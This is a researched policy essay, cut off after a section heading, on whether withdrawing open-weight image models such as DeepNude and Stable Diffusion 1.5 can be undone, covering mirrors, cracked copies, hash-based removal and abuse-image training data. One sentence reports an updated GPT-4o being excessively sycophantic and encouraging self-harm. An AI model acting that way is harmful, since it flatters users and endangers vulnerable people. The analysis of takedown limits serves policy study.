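# What withdrawn image-generation models show about whether releasing model weights can be undone

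## What does it mean to say that a model release cannot be undone?

An image-generation model is a trained computer system that makes pictures, usually from a written description. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and let people use it through a website. Others publish it as a file that anyone can download. Some of these files have later been withdrawn, meaning that the publisher or the site hosting the file stopped offering it. The makers of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, withdrew it in 2019. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image model, disappeared from its official page in 2024, and in 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai removed tens of thousands of models of real people. In all three cases, copies continued to circulate.

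Many writers on AI policy hold that publishing a model is irreversible, and they cite this as a reason for caution before release. We can check that claim against the withdrawn image models, but what we should check depends on what "irreversible" means, which in turn depends on how the files work.

### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

The main part of such a release is the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. During training, the developer runs the model on many examples, adjusts these numbers until the results are good, and saves the weights to a file. A checkpoint is a complete set of weights that can generate images without any other model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run on their own hardware.

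Weights are as easy to copy as program code, but harder to replace if every copy is lost. A programmer who knows what a lost program did can write a new one, but nobody can write weights by hand, and producing them again takes an expensive training run. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, without which outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. If even one copy of the weights survives, the whole model survives, and nobody has to pay to train it again.

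Many of the files people share are adapters, small add-on files that change what a checkpoint produces. People usually make them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small matrices to the model's layers and trains only those, leaving the original weights frozen (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025, *Deepfakes on Demand*). If a layer's weights form a table *W* of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers, the adapter might hold two thin tables, *B* with 1,000 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 1,000 columns, for a total of 16,000 numbers. The layer then computes with *W* + *BA*. The adapter file contains *B* and *A* but none of *W*, so it can't produce an image without the checkpoint or, in practice, a close relative of it. A likeness model, which is trained to reproduce one real person's appearance, is usually an adapter of this kind.

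### How a file spreads, and how far a withdrawal reaches

A release normally starts on a host, a site such as Hugging Face, Civitai or GitHub that stores model files for download. Every download makes a full copy. The software that runs models commonly saves the file in a local cache on the user's disk, so many people hold a copy they never decided to keep. Some users upload the unchanged file again from another account or on another site. Anyone can recognise this copy, called a mirror, by its hash, a short code computed from the file that is the same for identical files and changes if the file is altered. Others share the file by torrent, a method in which downloaders' computers pass pieces of it to one another without a central server. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA),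 describes how the French company Mistral AI published its language model Mixtral 8x7B this way.

A model also spreads in altered form, through the models derived from it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it was made by further training, compressing or merging another model's weights. Sharing an architecture or code is not enough. The software counterpart is a fork, a rewritten version of a program's code. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that families of derived models can be large and vary widely in size.

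How much of its parent a derivative preserves depends on how it was made. Full fine-tuning continues training all the parent's weights on new images, so the result contains the old checkpoint in changed form and runs without it. An adapter contains none of its parent and needs it to run. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) mapped the better-documented part of Hugging Face and found that only about half of the models descending from Stable Diffusion 1.4 used adapters, but that the share rose in later generations. If that holds for the undocumented part too, a larger proportion of the newer image models' descendants stop working for anyone who cannot get the parent.

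Repackaging also helps a model persist. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of language models stripped of their safety training, reports an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original. These copies are spread across separate accounts and registries, so removing an original leaves the model available elsewhere.

Withdrawing a model shuts off only one source of the file, so links and automated downloads that point there fail. A host can go further and delete identical files from its own servers by comparing hashes, but changing a single number in a file gives it a new hash, and no host can delete copies from private disks or another company's machines. Existing copies run exactly as before because they need no connection to the publisher.

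A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, because users never hold the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by a large international group of experts, places the release options on a scale. It runs from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through image services such as Midjourney and API access (a channel for requests from other software), to downloadable weights and finally weights together with all their data and code. The developer loses the power to switch a model off once its weights can be downloaded. Until then, a provider can monitor requests, limit their number and block a user at any time, as *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes.

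Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, set two OpenAI releases side by side. After an update of GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluation found that the model was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone, allowed no such step. (Even the rollback had a limit, of course: it changed the model and left whatever the model had already written where it was.)

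### The claim and its three readings

NTIA's report says in one passage that releasing weights, like releasing any digital data, "cannot feasibly be reversed", and in another only that it is difficult to reverse. Work from 2025 tends to be blunter. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button", and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that published weights "remain permanently accessible". The statements from 2026 are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled", and both Casper and colleagues and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) use the word "irreversibly". In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that a closed model can always be opened later, while open-weight models "cannot be retroactively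 closed". Their statement is somewhat more persuasive because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself.

Most of these works spend only a sentence or two on the point before turning to what developers and governments should do about it. In NTIA's example, the Mixtral torrent, the publisher gave up control on purpose, so it doesn't show what happens when a publisher tries to get control back.

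The sentences also mean different things. The weakest reading is that at least one working copy still exists somewhere, and "cannot be recalled" requires little more than that to be true. "Permanently accessible" is a claim about how easily a person who wants a surviving copy can get it, which is a matter of degree. The strongest reading is that use and harm continue after a withdrawal much as they would have without one. None of the works above puts it quite like that, but anyone who concludes that withdrawing a model is pointless has assumed it.

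A hypothetical case shows how much the readings can differ. Suppose a host offers a likeness model, and 10,000 new people download it every month. Each makes abusive pictures for a month and then loses interest. After 20 months, demand ends because better tools are available. If the host never withdraws the model, 200,000 people use it for abuse. Now suppose the host withdraws it after two months. Many of the first 20,000 users still have the file, and one of them privately passes it on to 200 newcomers a month. The total is then 20,000 + 18 × 200 = 23,600. The same file still circulates, but 88 per cent fewer people have used it for abuse.

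That percentage is the recall effectiveness, the share of the harm from a release that a later withdrawal averts. If *H₀* is the harm over the model's whole life without a withdrawal and *H₁* is the harm with one, recall effectiveness is (*H₀* − *H₁*) / *H₀*. Both totals include the harm done before the withdrawal, so delay lowers the maximum effectiveness a withdrawal can have. If the host in the example waits for 15 months, the total is 151,000 users and recall effectiveness is about 25 per cent, even though as many new users a month obtain the surviving copies as before.

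The example assumes that earlier downloaders lose interest and that all users do equal harm, and both assumptions can be disputed. If earlier downloaders stay interested, a withdrawal prevents less harm. If each of the 200 people a month who go to the trouble of getting a private copy does 50 times as much harm as a casual user, a withdrawal that cuts monthly use by 98 per cent cuts monthly harm by only about half. Where one determined person could do nearly all the damage, the first and third readings mean nearly the same thing.

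Several authors who call release irreversible in fact concede the gap between the readings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removal from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, while motivated ones can still get copies that somebody has stored or hosted again. Casper and colleagues grant that an end to service can make a model much less accessible. They cite Solaiman and colleagues, whose central distinction is between what is available and what is accessible: a person also needs hardware, skill and some usable interface before a file is of any use. For image models the interface matters a good deal. Solaiman and colleagues mention deepfake apps built on top of image generators, which people have used by and against minors. They also think that taking weights off hosting platforms can limit malicious access. (Solaiman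 works at Hugging Face, which has an interest in how people judge such removals, but she also knows the traffic from the inside.)

A public model can be hard to find even if nobody has withdrawn it. Horwitz and colleagues call most public models "effectively lost", because over 60 per cent of those on Hugging Face have no documentation. Tens of thousands of models have been trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection with a category for peacocks, yet a search for "peacock" on the site returned fewer than 100 results. A popular model that has just made the news is much easier to find, so this does not apply directly to the famous withdrawals. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people can get a model just because a copy exists.

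### The file and the capability

Even if a withdrawal deleted every copy of a model's weights, its capabilities might remain available, because many other models may also be able to make, for example, a convincing nude picture of a named person. The literature on open weights discusses this as marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what already exists. NTIA counts a risk from a future model as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from weights already in wide circulation. Tse and colleagues regard the added risk as minimal if a model merely repeats capabilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere.

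Deleting every copy of a likeness model removes the file but leaves the capability mostly intact, as long as people still have a suitable checkpoint and some photographs. Hawkins and colleagues report that people can produce a likeness model from as few as 20 images, in around 15 minutes, on a consumer-grade computer. Deleting every copy of the checkpoint would reduce the capability further, but only until users moved to another checkpoint.

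Proponents of this argument acknowledge that it has a limit. NTIA warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one.

Substitution between models makes the effects of past withdrawals hard to judge. Harm that continues after a withdrawal may come from surviving copies, which would support the claim of irreversibility, or from other models, which would leave the claim untested. Use of a withdrawn model may also fall only because a better one has appeared, rather than because of the withdrawal. Measuring a recall's effectiveness requires comparing what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without it, and download counters do not provide that estimate.

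### Why image models are the test case

Testing the claim requires models that were published, misused, and then withdrawn by their publisher or host. The warnings quoted above are mostly about other systems, chiefly general-purpose models that might one day help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and there is little recorded harm from such models. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred, though they did not treat this as evidence of safety.

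Image models are clearly misused on a large scale. Casper and colleagues describe modified open-weight image generators as the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 downloadable likeness models, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022, and many of the descriptions signalled an intent to make intimate images without consent. Publishers and hosts have responded with withdrawals, and the three cases differ in what was withdrawn. DeepNude was a finished app, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was a checkpoint on which many derivatives are based, and the models Civitai removed were mostly adapters, which work only with a checkpoint, and that checkpoint stayed in circulation.

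## What happened after DeepNude was withdrawn in 2019?

DeepNude's makers put the app on public sale on 23 June 2019 and withdrew it four days later. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report for the Amsterdam security company Deeptrace, describes a website with a demonstration and downloads for Windows and Linux. The free version covered each picture with a large watermark. The $50 version left only a small "FAKE" stamp in one corner, which was easy to crop out. The app needed about 30 seconds per picture and worked only on photographs of women.

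Motherboard's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* exposed the app on 26 June. In the article, an anonymous programmer calling himself Alberto said he had built it by training pix2pix on more than 10,000 nude photographs. Pix2pix is a free method for turning one kind of picture into another, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley developed in 2017. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes pictures, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. Alberto also argued that if he didn't make such a tool, someone else would within a year. His argument was self-serving but plausible, because the method was public and he had built the app alone after about two years of studying AI.

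The article sent so many people to the website that it crashed. On 27 June the makers announced that they would release no further versions. They wrote that the probability of misuse was too high and that they did not want to make money this way. They added, "Surely some copies of DeepNude will be shared on the web" (Cole, 2019, *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*). According to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*, they promised refunds, withdrew everyone's permission to use the app and urged people who had a copy not to pass it on. None of this affected the copies, which went on working. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American group that campaigns against non-consensual pornography, wished for a way to disable all the versions already out there, according to AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down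 after furor* (2019).

The number of copies in circulation is uncertain. Ajder and colleagues give 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users for June, both figures from the makers. A year later, a follow-up report from the same company gave the second figure as 95,000 downloads, which may not be the same thing, and neither report offers an independent count. The launch date is also somewhat uncertain. The Next Web's *This repulsive app generates nudes from photos of clothed women* (2019) puts it in March, while Mic's *An app that makes deepfake nudes was shut down by its creator* says that DeepNude appeared online some months before its app became public on 23 June. The makers' statement mentions expecting "a few sales every month", so some buyers may have had the program before the press noticed it.

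### The program and its model

The DeepNude program was a 155 MB download, according to The Next Web, and it needed another 2.1 GB of files to run. The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) identifies these as the trained model, split over three files, though The Next Web took them for software libraries. The program normally downloaded the model once, after installation, from storage that the makers rented on Amazon's cloud service.

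When the makers withdrew the app, they switched off this store and stopped activating paid licences, which could have limited the damage. Someone who had saved the installer but never run it now had a program without the model it needed to make pictures. If people had passed around only the installer, the shutdown would have stopped nearly all new use.

But anyone who had completed the installation already had the three files on disk, and within days people had got round both of the controls that the makers still held. The Register found that the copies on file-sharing networks included the model, so they worked without the cloud store. People also shared "cracked" copies, altered to run the paid version without a payment or the makers' activation system.

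Alberto had never meant to publish an open-weight model. He was selling a program, and The Register reports that its code slightly disguised the model data, probably to stop other programs from using it. The disguise didn't stop people from copying the program and the model together. His decision to run the model on customers' computers mattered more, because he could have switched DeepNude off for everyone if it had run on his own server. The Next Web's *Deepnudes developer shuts it down, but the damage is done* (2019) predicted on the day of the shutdown that the program would live on because it worked offline, and that others would develop it further.

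### The first weeks of copying

By Monday 1 July, four days after the shutdown, a group on the chat platform Discord was offering a version of DeepNude for a $20 "donation". Motherboard's *Discord Just Banned a Server Selling DeepNude* reports that the sellers advertised it as an improvement on the original and that Discord banned their server (a members' chat space) that morning. The organisers said they would open a website instead.

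That week, The Register found another server on the same platform that was promoting the software and had more than 20,000 members. A Register reader reported that hundreds of people were sharing cracked copies of the $50 version on file-sharing sites. Programmers had removed the watermarks and fixed some of the bugs that made the original crash.

These numbers measure interest better than use. A member of a chat server may never have obtained a working copy, and nobody counted how many of the shared files worked. The Register also notes that a number of the copies contained malware, which must have deterred some people and harmed others. But for anyone who found a clean copy, the withdrawal had made the product cheaper and more harmful to its victims. Before 27 June, a picture without the large watermark cost $50 and still carried a "FAKE" stamp. A week later, people could get a version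 that added no mark, for $20 or for free.

There were victims in these weeks, although the link to the app is harder to establish. Tardáguila (2019), writing for the journalism institute Poynter on 15 July, describes the case of Rose, a 27-year-old in Singapore who found a photograph of herself on a sex forum, altered so that she appeared naked instead of clothed. Tardáguila attributes the picture to an app of this kind but does not say how anyone traced it to DeepNude, or whether the person who made it used the program before or after the shutdown.

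### GitHub's removals

Meanwhile, programmers were publicly rebuilding DeepNude. The Register reports that some reverse-engineered the original program and others wrote their own versions after studying what it did. Several posted the results on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. GitHub had removed a number of these projects by 9 July, when Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* (2019) relayed the news.

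A GitHub spokesperson told Motherboard that the company does not monitor uploads but investigates reports of abuse, and that it had found a violation of its acceptable use policy. The spokesperson gave obscenity as the reason, saying the company did not condone "posting sexually obscene content". GitHub's guidelines at the time barred pornographic content, with exceptions for educational and artistic work. The rule fit awkwardly, since a code repository need not contain any pictures. It also did not cover the objection most critics had raised, that the tool made sexual images of women who had not agreed to them.

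GitHub filled that gap much later. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) opened an addition to GitHub's acceptable use policy to 30 days of public comment. GitHub now prohibits projects designed for or promoting the creation of sexually explicit media of people without their consent. It judges each project in context, including how its authors configure and market it.

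Motherboard reported that one removed project's developers called it an unfinished "open-source reimplementation" based on reverse-engineering the original. Another project's developers wrote that it held only the core algorithm and no user interface. The removed projects were derivatives of DeepNude's code, and Motherboard does not report whether any of them came with the three model files. If they did not, a user still had to find the original weights or train new ones.

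It is also unclear whether the makers contributed to this second wave. Harin (2019), in *GitHub Bans Copies Of DeepNude, The App Used To Undresses Women*, writes that one of the repositories GitHub removed belonged to DeepNude's creator. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a study of how platforms govern shared models, instead reports that the original creator took the repository down himself after an outcry. Harin's site is a weak source, and the academic account does not go into detail. If either is right that the repository was the creator's, however, the makers published some of the code on GitHub themselves, and no one had to extract that code from a leaked copy.

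The removals did not last long. On 15 July Tardáguila found the code still easy to locate on a popular code-hosting site. A day later, *The Scariest Thing About DeepNude Wasn’t the Software* (Alptraum, 2019) reported that open-source copies had recently resurfaced on GitHub. *GitHub bans copies of ‘DeepNude’ app that undresses women in photos* (Thalen, 2019) reported that the software was also spreading elsewhere. GitHub acted only after receiving complaints, so a new copy could stay up at least until someone complained.

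### Descendants and imitators

A later tool may contain DeepNude's weights, either unchanged or after further training, or it may use DeepNude's code with newly trained weights. Or its makers may have taken only the idea of a one-click tool that makes a clothed person in a photograph appear nude. Only the use of DeepNude's weights or code shows that the withdrawn files did further harm.

Some later copies of DeepNude may have come from the makers themselves. On 19 July, three weeks after writing that they did not want to make money this way, they sold DeepNude through an online business marketplace for $30,000. Ajder and colleagues report that the buyer was anonymous. Nobody has said exactly what the sale included, but if it included the source code and the weights, someone with a commercial reason to use them then had both. This makes DeepNude a flawed test of whether a determined publisher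 can recall a model, because its publishers stopped offering the app to the public and then sold it.

By September 2019 two new websites were selling what they called an improved DeepNude, for between $1 per photograph and $20 for a month of unlimited use. Ajder and colleagues describe it as "allegedly" improved and do not identify the software behind either site. DeepNude was famous by then, so the sellers could have used its name for unrelated software.

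The best-documented successor is a bot on the messaging service Telegram. Users sent it a photograph of a woman and received a fake nude. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli investigated it for Sensity, formerly Deeptrace, in *Automating Image Abuse* (2020). The bot had launched on 11 July 2019, two weeks after DeepNude was shut down. By the end of July 2020, its users had publicly shared 104,852 of its pictures on two associated channels, an increase of 198 per cent in three months. That implies about 35,000 pictures by the end of April and some 70,000 more over the next three months, around a year after DeepNude's withdrawal.

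Sensity's team treats the total as an estimate of the number of women targeted. One woman may appear in several pictures, which would make the estimate too high, but the team thinks the true number is probably much higher because nobody knows how many pictures users kept to themselves. In a poll of the bot's users, 70 per cent said they were mainly interested in private individuals, and 16 per cent chose celebrities. A limited number of the pictures appeared to show children.

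Whether all this counts as harm from DeepNude depends on whether the bot was built from it. Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse* (2020) says that an open-source version of DeepNude "likely" provided the bot's core function, and Giorgio Patrini, the company's head, calls the bot "an evolution" of DeepNude in his summary of the findings. The report does not describe a comparison of code or weights. The circumstantial evidence is decent. The bot worked only on women, as DeepNude did, and two weeks is a short time to collect thousands of photographs, train a model and build a service around it. Its operator also gave away watermarked pictures and charged for removing the mark, much as Alberto had. But someone who had started earlier, with pix2pix and similar photographs, would have ended up with a bot that looked the same from outside. The bot was running eight days before the makers sold DeepNude,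 so its operator cannot have got the original version through that sale.

If the investigators are right, the bot also shows how a withdrawn model can come back into wide use without becoming any easier to find. Patrini told The Verge in 2020 that other versions of the same core were freely available online but that using them took programming knowledge. Running DeepNude at a reasonable speed also normally took a computer with a graphics processor. The bot's operator ran the software on outside servers, so one person with a copy and the necessary knowledge could serve users who needed only a phone and did not have to find, install or understand any file. The bot's seven channels had a combined membership of just over 100,000, with some people counted more than once.

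The bot was in principle easier to stop than a downloaded program, because its users depended on the operator's servers and on Telegram. Sensity reported its findings to Telegram, the police and VK, the Russian social network where the bot was being advertised. Neither company had replied by the time of publication. Italy's data protection authority then opened an investigation into Telegram.

There is less evidence that tools that appeared after the bot were derived from DeepNude. In 2021 HuffPost's *A Powerful New Deepfake Tool Has Digitally Undressed Thousands Of Women* described a commercial website that undressed photographs in seconds for free, and called it far more advanced than DeepNude. The better results suggest new training or a new model, though the developers may still have started with DeepNude's code. HuffPost's comparison is about what the site could do and gives no evidence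 of where its software came from.

Most services that appeared from about 2022 onwards are unlikely to have been built from DeepNude's weights, for technical reasons. The research company Graphika, cited in Fortune (2023), linked the growing popularity of undressing apps to the release of several open-source diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Its networks differ so much from DeepNude's pix2pix networks that a developer cannot turn one into the other by further training. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the forum 4chan, also attributes a dramatic expansion of the practice to diffusion models. It reports that researchers have since audited 20 websites that sell nudification, and that newer general image editors can do the same thing. Services that run on diffusion models took at most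 a business idea from DeepNude, so the harm they cause is not evidence that its withdrawal failed.

### The original files today

In the first days of July 2019, The Register published the last detailed, first-hand description of the original program and its three model files in circulation. In September, Ajder and colleagues reported that people were still repackaging the software and distributing it through code repositories and torrents. They concluded that its makers had lost control of it as soon as it could be downloaded. In October 2020, Sensity's team wrote that programmers had reverse-engineered the software and that "enhanced forms" were available through similar channels. These forms may or may not contain the original weights.

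Later sources mostly just mention DeepNude by name. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), a paper on tools for making fake intimate images of adults, lists it among other codebases. The only finding about DeepNude that the paper quotes, that the algorithm could not make such images from images of men, repeats the wording of Deeptrace's 2019 report. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, has accused GitHub of hosting three notorious technologies for sexual deepfakes, including DeepNude. It does not say whether it means the original program, one of the rewrites or an unrelated project with the same name.

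Comparing the hashes of files found today with those of the three model files from June 2019 could show whether they are the same, but none of these accounts reports such a check. Reporters and researchers have a good reason to leave out details that would help others find the software. The Next Web linked to the app in its first article, then removed the links and apologised after readers objected. Sensity withheld everything that would have identified the bot.

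The weights very probably still exist. Tens of thousands of people may have downloaded them, strangers were trading complete copies within a week, and a copy on one forgotten disk would be enough. But this is an inference from evidence from 2019 and 2020, when people were looking. Fossbytes' *DeepNude App Is Still Available On The Internet* included the words "basically forever" in its headline about a week after the shutdown, which was far too early to know. Nobody has documented whether a person searching in 2026 would get the original model, a rewrite with other weights, or malware under a familiar name.

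## What happened after Stable Diffusion 1.5 was withdrawn in 2024?

The first attempt to withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5 came almost as soon as the model was public. The Stable Diffusion models grew out of research by Patrick Esser of the New York company Runway and Robin Rombach of the German university LMU Munich. The company Stability AI paid for the computing power. In October 2022 Runway uploaded version 1.5 to the hosting site Hugging Face under its own name, and Stability AI asked the site to remove it, calling the upload a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property.

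Runway and Stability AI's dispute over the model played out on a public discussion page, *Legal issue(s)*. Hugging Face employee julien-c marked the model as disputed and wrote that the company was still waiting for a formal legal request but might disable the model's page. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, pointed out that the research and code had been open since the year before, and thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and the model stayed up.

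If Stability AI had insisted, Hugging Face might have removed the model while it was new, when a withdrawal is most effective. But people had already begun copying it. One commenter on the page described typing the command to download the whole model while reading the argument. Another quoted the licence, which gives everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy the model and pass it on, subject to conditions. If this commenter read the licence correctly, nobody needed Runway's permission to put up a mirror when the model was withdrawn two years later.

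Several commenters suspected that Stability AI had been holding 1.5 back until it could make sexual images harder to produce. The company's next release fits that guess. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for version 2.0. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model". (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual content.) A model that has learned to depict children and sexual content can combine the two. Some users protested the removal, and 1.5, whose training data included sexual images, remained very popular.

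### The abuse images in the training data

A year later, researchers found a further reason to withdraw 1.5. Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it on parts of LAION-5B, the German non-profit LAION's index of more than 5 billion links to online pictures, with their captions. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, 1.5 is version 1.2 trained for another 595,000 steps on a LAION subset.

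In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material. He used cryptographic hashes, which find exact copies of known abuse images, and perceptual hashes such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which also find resized or re-saved copies because pictures that look alike get similar codes. He then searched for pictures that resembled the known ones and ran classifiers, programs that estimate what a picture contains. According to the observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the material. They reported matches to the US clearing house for such cases, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

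According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024), researchers found more than 3,000 suspected images in the dataset. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, which is about a third of the suspected images and 0.000017 per cent of the dataset.

It is hard to know how such a small share of abuse images affects a model. Thiel's report, quoted by 404 Media, says the images did not necessarily change the output drastically, because the model can already combine what it has learned about sexual activity with what it has learned about children. The report adds that the images probably still have some influence, and that repeated copies are a particular concern because they reinforce pictures of specific victims. A case study by Thorn, an American child-protection non-profit, published by Partnership on AI (2024), calls 1.5 a "uniquely high risk" both because of the abuse images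 and because its developers trained it on sexual pictures of adults alongside harmless pictures of children.

The second cause is harder to fix. If the danger came mainly from the thousand or so abuse images, a developer could delete them and train the model again. If it comes mainly from the combination, a model trained without any abuse images could still produce them, and the relevant remedy is Mostaque's, which is to remove one of the two ingredients.

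The counts also cover all of LAION-5B, so they don't show how many of these images 1.5 learned from, either directly or through the earlier versions it was trained from. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) treats it as well known that 1.5 was trained on such material. That is probably right, but the counts alone don't establish it.

Thiel recommended that people who had made training sets from LAION-5B delete them or have them cleaned. He told reporters that "Legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download", referring to the older Stable Diffusion model, and especially to versions that lacked safeguards and that people often used for abuse. Fortune described the aim as making the model disappear "from all but the darkest corners of the internet". Thiel expected copies to survive and wanted them to be hard to find, which was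 a more modest goal than fully reversing the release.

### What LAION could do with a dataset

LAION acted at once. On 19 December 2023 it took its datasets down, in what LAION (2023) called a temporary step "in an abundance of caution". It also urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. (It complained later that it had heard of the report only a day ahead, from journalists, though the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months.)

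The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. In early 2023, LAION had computed hashes of the linked pictures for another purpose. It compared these with about 16 million hashes of known abuse material from child-protection organisations and with further lists from Thiel, so its staff never had to open a suspected link. LAION removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. It also dropped entries that were merely suspicious, about 65 million from one version and 176 million, or 3 per cent of the total, from a stricter one.

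LAION (2024) calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to abuse material known to its partners. It argues that the true number is much lower because more than half of the links were probably dead. This is a fair point about downloading the dataset in 2024, but it is less reassuring about the models, because a link that was dead in 2024 may well have worked in 2022, when developers were collecting training images. Hash lists also cannot find abuse images that nobody has reported.

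The clean-up of LAION-5B shows why a dataset is easier to repair than a model. The dataset is a list, so anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new one and delete the entries that were removed. The comparison is safe to share because the few dangerous links are hidden among tens of millions of harmless ones. A checkpoint has no entries to delete, because each training picture slightly changes a great many of the same numbers. A developer who wants the images out has to withdraw the weights or train new ones.

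LAION also gave people a reason to switch to its cleaned dataset, which was nearly as large as the old one and carried less legal risk. By June 2026, an old address for part of the dataset led to the cleaned copy, though visitors had to share their contact details first. Nobody can say how many old copies their owners cleaned or deleted, but the copies decay because they consist of links to pictures that disappear over time. The weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, by contrast, work as well today as they did in 2022, and users had protested against version 2.0, the closest thing to a cleaned successor.

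### Runway's removal

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, eight months after Thiel's recommendation and a day before LAION re-released its dataset. The next day, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

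The timing suggests that outside pressure was another reason for the removal. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still public. IEEE Spectrum's article, written by safety researchers who had put the same question to Hugging Face and Civitai, described the removal as "seemingly in response". That same week, French authorities had arrested the head of Telegram in an investigation that partly concerned child abuse images, which gave every platform a reason to think about its liability.

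Both explanations could be true. The model was almost two years old, and a company may bring forward a retirement it had already planned. But leaving an unmaintained model online usually does its publisher no harm, and this one was still popular. Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, found that Hugging Face had recorded over 6 million downloads of it in the previous month, more than for any other image generator on the site. Runway did not answer the researchers' questions, and its one-sentence statement does not mention child safety.

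The number of people using 1.5 was surely much smaller than Allen's figure of 6 million downloads, because a program that fetches the model each time it starts on a new machine can add many downloads without adding a user. The figure does show how much software still depended on Runway's page.

### Broken software and new copies

Some of that software broke immediately. On 30 August, dn6, a developer of Hugging Face's Diffusers library for running image models, posted advice for people affected by the removal. Many models based on 1.5 circulate as a single file that holds the weights but no full description of how the layers fit together. When a user loaded such a file, Diffusers automatically looked up the missing description on Runway's page, which had been removed.

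With the page gone, a user could have a complete model on disk and still be unable to load it in the usual way, because Diffusers relied on that page for a few lines of text describing the model. Users whose computers had saved Runway's files from an earlier session were unaffected. Everyone else could add one setting that sent Diffusers to a different page for the description, and dn6 suggested the page of a popular model derived from 1.5. DeepNude's installer had also failed when its makers closed their online store, but in that case the missing part was the model itself.

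The withdrawal caused newcomers some confusion and a wait for answers when they ran into dead links. On Hugging Face's forum, a user named aki0327, who wanted to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 further, got an error message and thought the licence agreement was the problem. A reply explained that the repository no longer existed and named a community mirror "with the same content". On the page of an add-on that needed 1.5, muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned other users that the base model had been gone since August 2024 and told them to use another.

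Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is the best-documented mirror. Comfy-Org, which develops a widely used interface for image models, describes the upload as an archive for testing old models and for accessibility. It says one file is "the exact original hash-identical model as uploaded by RunwayML", which anyone who kept Runway's file can check. A second file holds the same model at lower numerical precision. It makes nearly the same pictures, but a host that searched for the hash of Runway's file would miss it.

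Other people copied the copies. A duplicate of Comfy-Org's archive had 3 monthly downloads in July 2026, and a re-upload labelled as version 1.5, with no description, had 9,410 in April 2025. These counts are tiny next to the 6 million before the removal, but neither copy was the main replacement. The community mirror that users recommended to each other presumably took over most of the traffic, but without a dated download count for it, we can't tell how much of the original demand remained.

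The copying was done openly. In August 2026 another mirror was still labeled as a copy of Runway's deprecated page, with a note that it had no connection to Runway. Converted versions were also public, including OpenVINO's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov*, which adapts the model to another software toolkit, and Hugging Face's own version for Apple computers. Another conversion, on a page headed *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, lists the community mirror as its source, and its developer reports checking that the numbers match. Hugging Face does not track downloads of this conversion, so any total would omit them. For new projects, the mirror has replaced the original.

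### Models built on 1.5

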